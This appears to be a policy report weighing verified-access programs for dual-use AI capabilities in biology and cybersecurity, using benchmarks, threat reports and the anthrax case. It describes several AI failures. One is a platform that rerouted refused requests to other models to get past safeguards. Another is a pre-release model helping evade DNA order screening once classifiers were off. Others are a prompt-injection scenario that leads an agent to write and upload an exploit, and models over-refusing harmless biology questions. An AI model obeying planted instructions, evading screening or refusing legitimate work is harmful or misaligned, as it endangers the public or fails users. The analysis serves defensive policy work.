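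OpenAI can audit the company's paperwork throughout the access period by asking for more documents. It can also add conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund.

The company also accepts financial liability. If someone violates the terms using the company's access and OpenAI has to pay a third party as a result, the company must cover the damages and legal costs. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt. The clause gives the company a reason to watch its staff, and a company usually has more money and reputation to lose than an individual who verified their identity with a passport and a selfie. But the company pays only after the harm is done, and no biotechnology company could cover the damages from a pandemic.

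Much of this also depends on the customer's honesty. OpenAI can check that a company exists and employs the applicant, but it largely has to take the company's word that access reviews happen. If a scientist misuses the model, OpenAI finds out only if the company notices and reports it or OpenAI's own monitoring detects it. Good institutional standing doesn't rule out misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

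Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic monitors use of its products and may limit, suspend or end the access of any user it suspects of a violation, even without a special agreement. An agreement makes the threat of termination more serious, because a whole institution can lose access over one employee's misuse. The agreement also makes someone inside the institution responsible for spotting misuse early.

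### How Anthropic keeps permission from reaching unvetted customers

An organization approved under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program could build a product on the model and sell it to people whom nobody has vetted. If the organization's permission extended to those customers, a criminal could avoid vetting by buying the product. The program's rules are designed to prevent this.

By default, approval covers only internal use, meaning security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers independent hunting for flaws under another company's bug bounty rules. For anything the organization does for its customers, Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product, and its decision depends on how much control the customer has over the model:

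| Type of use | What the customer can do | Can the organization apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receives finished work that the organization's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output | Yes |
| Constrained product | Uses a defensive security tool, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output | Yes, for Defense Access only and with data retention on |
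| Unconstrained product | May be able to prompt the model | Not yet |

These rules matter most for penetration testing firms, because nearly all their work is for clients. A firm with Red Team Access may not use it on a client's systems until Anthropic has also approved the service. The firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without this approval violates the terms and may lose its place in the program.

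Likewise, when a company hires outside testers, the testing firm should apply for its own access so that Anthropic vets the people who write the prompts.

Under the managed-service rule, clients can't use the model themselves, but Anthropic still doesn't vet them. A criminal could hire an approved firm to test someone else's server and receive a report on how to break in. The firm has to prevent this by checking who owns the server. Anthropic relies on the firm to know its clients, much as OpenAI relies on a research institution to know its scientists.

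### Which biology should approval unlock?

A company that vets an institution properly still has to decide which questions its scientists may ask. *BioTIER*, the July 2026 benchmark from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, divides biological content into three sets:

| Set | Content | Prompts | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow range of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Nobody, except researchers who test the safeguards |
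| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

For the most dangerous set, the researchers also recommend removing the content from models' training data. An additional label marks questions about Select Agents, which are pathogens and toxins under special government regulation. A company can use this label to keep refusing such questions even when a verified scientist asks.

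OpenAI's Special Access Program similarly offers more detail in dual-use areas but no help with weaponization. OpenAI describes that line in a sentence, while the benchmark defines it through hundreds of examples. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review.

The researchers gave the prompts to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, without tools or follow-up questions. They counted an answer as a refusal if a filter blocked it or it lacked the substance of what the user asked for. Three other models judged by majority vote whether an answer had that substance.

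Refusal rates on the two restricted sets combined ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Most of the harmless questions these two models refused were close to risky subjects, so the models were too strict near that boundary, not across biology in general.

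Even the strictest models had a large gap in their refusals. One unnamed topic in the most dangerous set accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic.

Refusal rates also changed within weeks. The researchers first tested four leading models in May and repeated the test on July 2:

| Model | Restricted prompts refused in May | In July |
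|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini's filters accounted for none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July. Google made Gemini much stricter on dangerous questions, but Gemini and the other three models still answered about as many harmless biology prompts as before.

These rates are for anonymous users, and a high rate is not the right goal for every user. For a verified scientist, a model that followed the researchers' recommendations perfectly would refuse the 249 most dangerous restricted prompts and answer the other 149, which is a refusal rate of 63%. GPT-5.5 came close to that rate in May without knowing who was asking, so it was presumably refusing some of the wrong prompts. To find out whether an access program unlocks the right content, someone would have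 to test an approved account and report results for the two restricted sets separately.

The researchers see practical obstacles to opening the middle set. Scientists may share their credentials or attackers may fake them, institutions differ in how well they oversee their staff, and intent is harder to verify than identity. Attackers can also use open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts at least some of the time. The benchmark does not measure whether those answers were correct or useful, so the count is an upper limit on the help an attacker could get.

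### When approval removes the wrong layer

Which safeguards a company relaxes for approved users can matter a great deal, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio received access to the model on October 26, about three weeks before its public release, and tested versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards.

One task measured whether the model would help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The results depended on which safeguards were active:

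| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| All public safeguards on | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, corrected version | 100% |
| No biology safeguards at all | 0% |

Earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra, refused every request even with the classifiers off, but the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. SecureBio considers this substitution only a partial protection, because a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

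SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. The corrected model refused every request by itself. SecureBio does not report that any customer had used the faulty version.

Testing the model with its public safeguards on could not have revealed this fault, because the classifiers stopped every request and hid the model's own willingness to help. SecureBio points out that attackers can trick classifiers and that a company may turn them off for trusted access. If OpenAI had given a vetted institution the early version without classifiers, a malicious employee there would have met almost no resistance on this task.

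By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all advanced cybersecurity requests after OpenAI removed the system-level guardrails. Switching off classifiers can therefore change almost nothing or remove almost all protection, depending on the model and the task. A company has to test each combination of safeguards it gives to approved users, and repeat the tests when it changes the model.

Companies also relax safeguards for people who work for them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Without those classifiers, only the model's own training could have led it to refuse a dangerous biology request.

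## The case that verified access solves the dual-use dilemma

The access programs rest on the idea that verified facts about a user allow better decisions than a closer reading of the prompt. Wybitul gave the fullest argument for this in 2025, before the cybersecurity programs existed. He took up a question that Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues raised in their 2024 survey, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*: how could a provider detect requests for dual-use capabilities as they arrive and answer only authorized users? Wybitul's paper, which he calls "only a high-level proposal", includes no working system or experiments.

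### Why a closer reading of the prompt is not enough

In Wybitul's example about viral surface proteins, a vaccine developer choosing a target might need to know which features antibodies recognize. Someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system needs the same information, as one step among several.

Wybitul therefore treats the problem as separate from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Even a model that nobody could trick would have to answer or refuse this question without knowing who asked it. Unlearning, which aims to remove selected knowledge from a trained model, does not help either, because it also denies the vaccine developer the answer.

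*Know Your Scientist* adds that the output of AI protein-design tools is itself hard to judge, because nobody can reliably predict from a new protein's sequence whether it would be harmful. Screening software can compare the sequence with known pathogens, but it misses designs that don't resemble them. The paper therefore proposes asking "whether the user generating that output is one we trust". Better science might one day make harmful sequences easier to recognize, but it would not reveal why someone is asking about viral surface proteins.

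### How the access controls would work

In Wybitul's framework, a company and experts in the field make two decisions before the system goes live. They sort sensitive knowledge into content categories, and they decide what verification a user needs for each one. He gives this example for pathogen biology:

| Risk | Example of content | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
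| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

The experts would have to define finer categories than those in existing rules, which mostly list whole organisms or compounds. For a dangerous pathogen, they might consider separately how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and operate the special equipment. They would then rate each piece of knowledge by how often it serves harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it lists the ingredients of certain weapons as well as the weapons. Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of pieces that harmless research also needs. In those cases, any category broad enough to stop an attacker would also cover much ordinary work.

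For moderate risks, Wybitul suggests a commercial identity service or ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a permanent identifier. He estimates a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. An identity check provides little evidence of a person's purpose, but in his view it is useful because it leaves a record for investigators and deters people who do not want their name on one. For high risks, he would rely on certifications that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

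The system must also recognize when an answer falls into a restricted category. Wybitul considers three methods:

- A company could train separate models with different knowledge and send each user to the one they may use. Tricking a model would gain an attacker nothing if the knowledge isn't in it, but the company might have to maintain dozens of models.
- A company could build one model with a small module for each category. It would remove the sensitive knowledge from an existing model and train a new one to imitate the result. During this training, examples about virology would change only the virology module. Whenever that module became active, an outside mechanism would look up the user's permissions and stop the answer if necessary. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would also lose access to what it knows.
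- A company could scan answers with a separate classifier. Companies already use such classifiers and can update them quickly. To keep answers fast, however, they may use a classifier that is less capable than the model, and an attacker can exploit the difference, for instance by asking for the answer in a cipher.

Wybitul describes the module-based method as entirely theoretical, and nobody had tested any of the three methods for sorting answers into risk categories. The current programs mostly adjust classifiers. OpenAI does have separate permissive models, but the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, so someone who jailbroke the ordinary model could still get much of the same knowledge.

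Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which everyone gets the capable model and a permission check runs only when someone tries to use a dual-use capability. More people can have the model because ordinary requests never trigger the check. The check also adds a barrier on top of refusal training, since a user who talks the model into answering still lacks permission. The arrangement works only if the system recognizes when a request involves a dual-use capability.

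The same paper recommends checking whether a user's requests over time match their stated purpose, and penalizing attempts to avoid monitoring. It draws a comparison with bank customers who split up transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, until lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. An attacker who breaks a harmful question into ordinary ones does much the same thing.

Wybitul's system would allow responses between a full answer and a flat refusal. If the classifier is confident that an answer is restricted, the company can refuse and tell the user which verification would unlock it. If the classifier is unsure, the company can let the model write the answer but keep more detailed logs and review the text before the user sees it. The company could also use a modified model to answer, or tighten the limits on users who repeatedly break the rules.

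### Opening what the model now refuses

Wybitul makes separate arguments about over-refusal and under-refusal, and the one about over-refusal is much stronger. A company can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse. A penetration tester whose request for an exploit is refused today could then either verify or accept the refusal. Someone who can't or won't verify is no worse off, so Wybitul calls this a strict improvement on the current situation.

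The argument holds even if the system works badly. If a classifier mistakes a harmless question for a restricted one, the user loses nothing, because the company would have refused that question anyway. If verification is slow and only a few people finish it, those few still benefit.

But "nobody loses" is true only of the users. If an attacker gets approved, the public loses, because the attacker gets answers that the company used to withhold. Wybitul replies that companies can make verification strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries". Whether the program is worthwhile then depends on how many honest users it helps for each attacker it admits, and on how much harm that attacker can do.

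### Closing what the model now answers

Reducing under-refusal means restricting answers that anyone can get today. Wybitul accepts that this burdens legitimate users even if the system makes no mistakes, because they must now verify themselves to get what they had before. His leading example, a question about viral surface proteins, illustrates this burden. Current safety systems generally answer such ordinary-looking questions, which is why an attacker can assemble a harmful answer from them.

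A company can control how much the system inconveniences users by trying it on some of them first, measuring the inconvenience, and then adjusting the classifier's threshold or the strictness of the verification. Wybitul thinks that in many fields the best choice may be to leave things as they are. He makes an exception for pathogen biology, citing a 2025 study in which leading models showed more practical laboratory knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. He also expects the case for verified access to grow stronger in other fields as models improve, because specialist knowledge will become more valuable to professionals and more dangerous if misused.

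To show that verification would be a small burden, he imagines a crude system that requires it for every question about pathogens. He estimates that this would affect 0.85% of queries and notes that Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system from Anthropic, wrongly refuse about 0.5%.

The estimate comes from the second version of the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymized conversations on Claude.ai's free and Pro plans. Anthropic grouped the conversations by topic and published each topic's share. Wybitul added up the shares of topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "genom", "immune" or "infect", excluding those with fragments such as "nutri" or "agric". A similar search for all biology topics gave 2.98%.

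The data are now old. On March 27, 2025, Anthropic (2025) released that version of the index, which covers use of Claude.ai after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that the share of scientific and educational use was rising, so the figure may well be higher today.

Wybitul presents 0.85% as an upper limit because a real system would restrict far less than all of pathogen biology. But the figure could be too high or too low as a measure of pathogen questions. The search included fragments such as "neuro" and "cell", which match plenty of biology unrelated to pathogens. It also missed any pathogen question within a topic whose name did not mention biology. The data exclude business customers and programmers who use Claude through the API, a group that probably includes drug companies.

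The share of conversations that include pathogen questions is also a poor guide to how many people would have to verify themselves. Suppose that everyone has 100 conversations a year and that pathogen questions are spread evenly among users. About 57% of users would then ask at least one such question in a year and have to verify themselves. If virologists and biology students instead ask nearly all of them, only a small part of the public would have to verify, but the requirement would affect most of the virologists' and students' work. The second case is probably much closer to the truth, but the dataset does not confirm this.

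The 0.85% is the paper's only new measurement, and it concerns the downside of verification. Wybitul says verification would deter at least some attackers but doesn't estimate how many. His conclusion that the benefit already outweighs the downside in pathogen biology therefore rests on a judgment about how bad a pandemic would be, not on a measured result.

*Know Your Scientist* also argues that verification would cause researchers little inconvenience. They already need approval for laboratory work and grants, so one more request through their institution adds little work, and an institution can sponsor an independent researcher. Banks verify every customer and still process payments worldwide. Most protein designs are also useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution. This argument is plausible for specialized design tools, but the paper distinguishes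 them from general chat models, which many people use for legitimate purposes, so it gives little support to restricting questions on Claude.ai.

### Giving defenders the advantage

Proponents of differential access want companies to distribute advanced cybersecurity capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. They argue that companies too often decide what to withhold based on possible misuse, without considering which defenders could use the capability safely.

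If AI models refuse everyone, attackers can still use open-weight models or steal a stronger one, and a government can build its own. Defenders who follow the rules then have weaker tools than their attackers. Hugging Face was in roughly this position during the July 2026 break-in.

How tightly a company should control access depends mainly on what the model can do:

| Approach | Suited to | What the company does |
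|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Opens them widely and encourages defenders to adopt them, for example with early access or discounts |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Vets users, gives them different levels of access and monitors use |
| Deny by default | Capabilities that could give a criminal group the power of a state | Admits a few defenders, or runs the model itself and gives them only the results |

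The choice also depends on the defender. Proponents look at how much other people rely on an organization and at how well it can secure and use an advanced model. Three kinds of defender come out of this as priorities:

- Keystone defenders, such as the makers of major operating systems, are both important and capable. When one of them fixes a flaw, it can protect a billion devices.
- Low-maturity critical actors, such as many utilities, are important but short of staff and money. A powerful model does little for them by itself, so a company may help them more by equipping the security firms that serve them.
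- Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, are less critical themselves but skilled enough to find flaws in software that many others use.

Credentials help a company judge not only whether an applicant is honest, but also how much protection it gets in return for the risk of granting access. An honest water utility may still be a poor choice for direct access, because criminals could steal that access. Anthropic follows similar logic in directing most operators of critical infrastructure to its program's lowest tier.

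The advantage is also temporary, since attackers eventually get comparable models. Early access protects people only if defenders find the flaws, write the patches and get users to install them before that happens. Users can take months to install a patch, and giving the software's maker a better model does not by itself speed that up.

### Identity checks instead of hand-picking

Someone has to decide who counts as a defender. In April 2026, while Anthropic was hand-picking users for Claude Mythos Preview, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) described OpenAI as focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

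OpenAI's three stated principles at the time were democratized access, iterative deployment and investing in ecosystem resilience. Iterative deployment means releasing models carefully and adjusting the safeguards as the company learns, so access can start narrow and widen later. Investing in ecosystem resilience covers grants and support for open-source security.

The argument for democratized access is about fairness. OpenAI wants to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". A company that chooses its partners by hand will tend to invite large, well-known organizations. A clear criterion such as identity verification gives an unknown researcher the same route to access as a famous firm. Software can also check far more applicants than a committee can.

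This is convincing for the lowest level of access, which depended mostly on an identity check, but less so for higher levels. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. For its current tiers, it weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, which no identity document can establish. As the model becomes more permissive, OpenAI moves back toward hand-picking users.

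OpenAI also acknowledged in May 2026 that broader access requires more confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, the company says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as one safeguard among several. Fichman and colleagues, who propose judging requests by their content, likewise think that tiers based on verification could improve the balance between helping defenders and preventing misuse but would not remove the risk. This more modest position is easier to defend than the claim in Wybitul's title.

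### Four premises

Even the modest version depends on four things being true:

- **Credentials separate the groups.** Legitimate users must hold the credential, or be able to get it, much more often than attackers. Otherwise it is no better than a claim of permission in the prompt. A biosafety certificate helps because few people who want to cause a pandemic have one, but it does nothing against a certified scientist who does.
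- **Credentials stay with their holders.** A company may check a person once and then answer requests from the account for months. It has to be the same person making them.
- **Legitimate users can obtain them.** Wybitul notes that some certifications do not exist in every country, and suggests that companies approve such users by hand in the meantime. If a model already refused a researcher's question, a certificate they cannot get leaves them where they were. If the model used to answer it, they lose the answer.
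- **The default stays the same for everyone else.** Wybitul's claim that no user loses depends on this. His plan for under-refusal deliberately gives it up.

The premise about the default is hard to check, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without an access program. Anthropic's wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 may simply reflect the model's greater abilities. But a company also has less reason to avoid over-refusing the public once it can send blocked professionals to an application form. A company with no way to vet users, though, might not have released its most capable model to anyone.

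## The case that identity does not reveal intent

Critics of verified access can accept that a company's checks work perfectly and still object that they don't solve the original problem, which is that the text of a request does not reveal its purpose. A credential adds facts about a person's history and usual work, but the same person can make one request for an honest purpose and a later one for a harmful purpose. A biosafety certificate, for example, shows that a scientist has trained for certain work, but not why the scientist is asking about a particular virus this evening.

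The objection that identity does not reveal intent matters most for the worst harms. Few people could turn a detailed answer about a pathogen into a weapon, and most of those who could are trained scientists with a laboratory. Access programs for biology exist to approve people with that background.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. In all five, the users got around the rules that keep Claude out of certain countries. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions.

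| Research | What Claude did | What the biology classifier did | Possible beneficial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Edited later research documents | Blocked the grant application | Vaccines and treatments |
| Adapting a highly lethal bird flu to mammals | Helped plan experiments and analyze data for several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Recognizing dangerous natural variants early |
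| Finding the genes that orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, use to evade immunity | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Did not block it | Weakening such viruses |
| Cataloging and optimizing venom toxins | Helped build the catalog and the design software | Mostly did not intervene | Painkillers and antidepressants |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Helped with the research and its progress reports | Mostly did not intervene | New therapies |

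A company can learn a lot about a user without learning the user's purpose, as the chikungunya case shows. In May 2026, the classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application. The application presented the work as civilian, but the researchers planned to do it at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models and, when Claude refused a request, sent it to a competitor's model. Later documents from the project described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, although the original proposal was to enhance the virus.

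Anthropic still does not claim that the scientists in any of the five cases intended harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

Outside experts disagree about what the cases mean. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told Volz that it showed state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Anthropic itself concluded only that state-linked institutions it worries about do significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls. In 30 days of activity from such institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

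Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes a more skeptical expert, the biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz, who thinks nobody can tell from these cases whether the research had any link to a weapons program. The pathogens are all current threats to public health, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. The users' secrecy could point to a weapons program, or they may have just wanted the best tools for their careers. To judge, Koblentz would examine the researcher's publications, the institution's ties, the funding and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons program. An AI company can check the publications, ties and funding when someone applies, but looking for other evidence of a weapons program is work for an intelligence agency.

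A scientist who answers every question truthfully may still be wrong about the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the program's overall goal.

The cases show that knowing a scientist's field and institution does not always reveal their purpose. They are not evidence that vetted scientists misuse their access, because Anthropic does not describe any of the five users as an approved member of an access program.

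Anthropic itself favors verification. It thinks trusted user programs are the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot identify intent in highly technical work. A program that checked country and institution would probably have rejected all five users. But it would have done so by deciding which institutions to trust, without finding out what anyone intended, and the same decision would have shut out the ordinary civilian science.

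### The anthrax letters

The best-known case of a suspected insider dates from the fall of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations, killing five people and sickening 17. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins had created and maintained the flask of spores to which investigators traced the letters.

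An identity check would have confirmed that Ivins was a leading specialist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. According to the Justice Department, his motive came from this work. He feared that the vaccine program would end, and the attacks revived it.

Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the spores in the letters shared genetic features with those in his flask, but that the data did not rule out other sources. The reviewers made no finding about his guilt. The Justice Department and the FBI replied that their conclusion rested on the whole investigation, not just the science. For example, Ivins had spent unusual hours alone in the laboratory just before each mailing and could not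 explain why.

GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found the genetic tests generally valid but criticized the lack of a common standard. One of the FBI's four contractors had skipped a key check of its test, so the case is weaker evidence than the official conclusion suggests. But if the spores did come from the flask, the sender was very probably someone with authorized access, whether or not it was Ivins.

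Better vetting might have kept Ivins away from anthrax. According to Lawfare, a panel of behavioral experts concluded that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. The Associated Press (2011) quotes the panel as adding "had they been known". His credential could have been more informative only if someone had examined his psychiatric history. OpenAI and Anthropic do not ask applicants for anything that intrusive.

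It is also unclear how much an AI model would help someone like Ivins. The Justice Department counted him among the very few researchers in the country who could make such pure spores, and he had that skill without AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which respondents said AI's chief threat is that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. If they are right, a credential that keeps unskilled people out addresses much of the danger. This becomes less true as models improve, because an expert-level model can also save an expert months of work.

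### Permission for a particular target

A penetration tester may have a contract to attack one company's servers and no right to attack anyone else's. The contract may also have expired. The tester's passport, certificates and employer are the same for the legal request and the illegal one.

A record of legitimate security work can be weak evidence of good intent, as one criminal in Anthropic's threat report shows. The person belonged to a cluster of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. They claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, those payments would have looked like good evidence in an application to Anthropic's access program, which lets applicants cite bug bounty work and asks them to make their profiles public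 so that reviewers can check them.

Anthropic's program addresses permission mainly through promises that organizations make when they apply, such as to get each test approved in advance and to keep to the approved uses. These promises are stronger than a claim in a prompt because a known organization makes them and can lose access by breaking them. But the organization makes them before anyone has chosen a target. When a tester later asks for an attack on a particular address, Anthropic usually has only the tester's description to connect the request to the promise.

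The model and its classifiers therefore still depend on what the user writes. The ban on stated malicious intent depends entirely on this, so the ban mainly catches careless people. In its discussion of biology, Anthropic observes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. A criminal with an approved account can leave out the motive, or invent the kind of scope and rules of engagement that models cited as a reason for complying in the tests by Jones and colleagues.

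Some permissions would be easy to check. Bug bounty programs publish lists of the systems that researchers may test, so a model with web access could check whether a target is on the list. The owner of a website could prove control of it by placing a code there. Anthropic already uses a similar check for applicants who reach Claude through a cloud provider. They must run a command to show that they administer the cloud account. Anthropic's published requirements do not include such a check for the systems being tested.

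A check like this would provide information that an identity check cannot. It would work well for a company testing its own website, but less well for a tester who breaks into an internal network and finds machines that nobody had listed.

### Requests the account holder did not write

An AI agent may act on instructions it finds in the files, web pages and messages it reads while working. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. Anthropic lists it among the methods of opportunistic criminals, who use it against installations of LiteLLM and OpenClaw, two tools for running AI models and agents. Anthropic does not give a success rate.

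Suppose an approved tester tells an agent to look for flaws in a client's code. One file contains a hidden instruction to write an exploit for an unrelated server and upload it to a website. If the agent obeys, the model gets a request from a verified firm, through a valid login, in a tier that allows exploit development. Every check has worked, yet the tester never asked for the exploit. More careful vetting of the tester would not help, because someone else wrote the instruction.

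Approval also makes a hidden instruction more dangerous. The default safeguards on an ordinary account might stop the exploit even if the agent followed the instruction, but on an approved account the tester's permission also applies to the hidden instruction.

Anthropic does not yet approve products whose customers can prompt the model, which removes one source of instructions from strangers. But if an approved product scans a customer's code, the model still reads text that an outsider may have written.

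An agent can also cause harm when no attacker has misled it. OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it already knew who was behind them.

### Controls inside the customer's organization

These gaps have led to calls for stronger controls where the model is used. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that a company is not ready to use cybersecurity AI just because a vendor has admitted it, and that businesses need their own guardrails. This makes sense because a testing firm knows, as the AI company does not, which contracts are in force, which systems they cover and which employee is working on each.

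Anthropic already requires some internal controls for its two higher tiers. Organizations must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use, and restrict the connections their computers can make to the outside.

The network restriction is the most interesting of these because it can work without anyone knowing the tester's intent. A firm could let an agent connect only to the addresses listed in the client's contract. An attack on any other server would then fail, whether a dishonest tester ordered it or the agent followed a hidden instruction. A firm could also require a second employee to approve each exploit before the agent runs it on a live system.

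Anthropic's published rules do not require firms to match their network restrictions to the scope of each test, and Defense Access does not require the restrictions. Defense Access users may be analyzing malware, so their agents also read hostile files. Even with network restrictions, a dishonest tester might copy an exploit and run it from home. In biology, the restrictions would achieve very little, since a scientist only has to read the answer and use it in the laboratory.

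### Deterrence, monitoring and revocation

Supporters of verified access can accept much of this and still argue that a company does not need to know what users intend, because people behave better when someone can trace their actions to them. Monitoring can catch many of those who misuse the model anyway, and the company can then revoke their access.

The evidence that identity checks deter attackers is indirect. An attacker who gives up at the check leaves little data, and a company cannot tell that person from an honest user who dislikes showing a passport. The effort people make to stay anonymous provides some support. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report used a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username. But the researcher was in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude and had to hide that to get any access, so the concealment does not prove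 a fear of being held responsible for the research.

People deterred from using one model may also switch to another. The chikungunya platform switched models automatically. Its developers wrote a test that failed if a sensitive biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

The anthrax case is limited evidence against deterrence. If Ivins sent the letters, he did so even though very few people had access to his flask. But in 2001 he had good reason to think nobody could trace the spores to it, because scientists had not yet developed the necessary genetic tests. According to the Justice Department, the investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 hours of work. For a time, investigators suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the FBI later cleared.

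An AI company's records could make it much faster to identify the person behind an account, so a verified user has more reason to expect to be caught. But investigators would first have to suspect that the attacker had used a model and know which company to ask. The risk of being caught would also do little to deter a scientist whose own government sponsors the work and would not prosecute it.

The evidence for monitoring is stronger. A classifier block led Anthropic to the chikungunya platform, and a company can learn more from a long series of messages than from a single prompt. Yet the bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and Anthropic still could not establish the person's intent. Volz reports that the company chose caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences. A company can close an account on suspicion alone, but it is still guessing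 at intent, as it does when it judges a single prompt. It has more evidence, but if it is wrong, an honest scientist loses the whole account.

Monitoring also requires records. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its cybersecurity program, but some organizations are exempt and can use it internally with zero data retention. For those customers, Anthropic has much less to examine if it later suspects misuse.

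Revoking access works better when the company has verified the user's identity. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. Identity checks would make this harder, because a convincing new passport is much harder to get than a new email address.

But revocation comes only after someone notices a problem. Ivins kept his laboratory access until November 2007, six years after the letters, according to an article posted by Rutgers NJMS, a medical school. Revocation also cannot undo the help a user has already received. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then, the group had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude.

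## How far a credential improves the trade-off between the two refusal errors

A credential helps whenever honest users hold it more often than attackers do, even if it doesn't reveal what a user intends. A short calculation shows how much it helps and which users it disadvantages.

Without new information, a company can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. For example, Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on security-related tests in Claude Code, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

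### When a company should answer

Suppose that many users send the same request and that a share p of them are malicious. Let L be the harm from answering one attacker, and C the cost of refusing one honest user, in the same unit. Answering a request then causes an expected harm of pL, and refusing it an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Answering is better when pL is smaller than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

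p < C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the tolerated share, the highest proportion of attackers at which answering still makes sense. If helping one attacker is 199 times as bad as refusing one honest user, the tolerated share is 1/200, or 0.5%.

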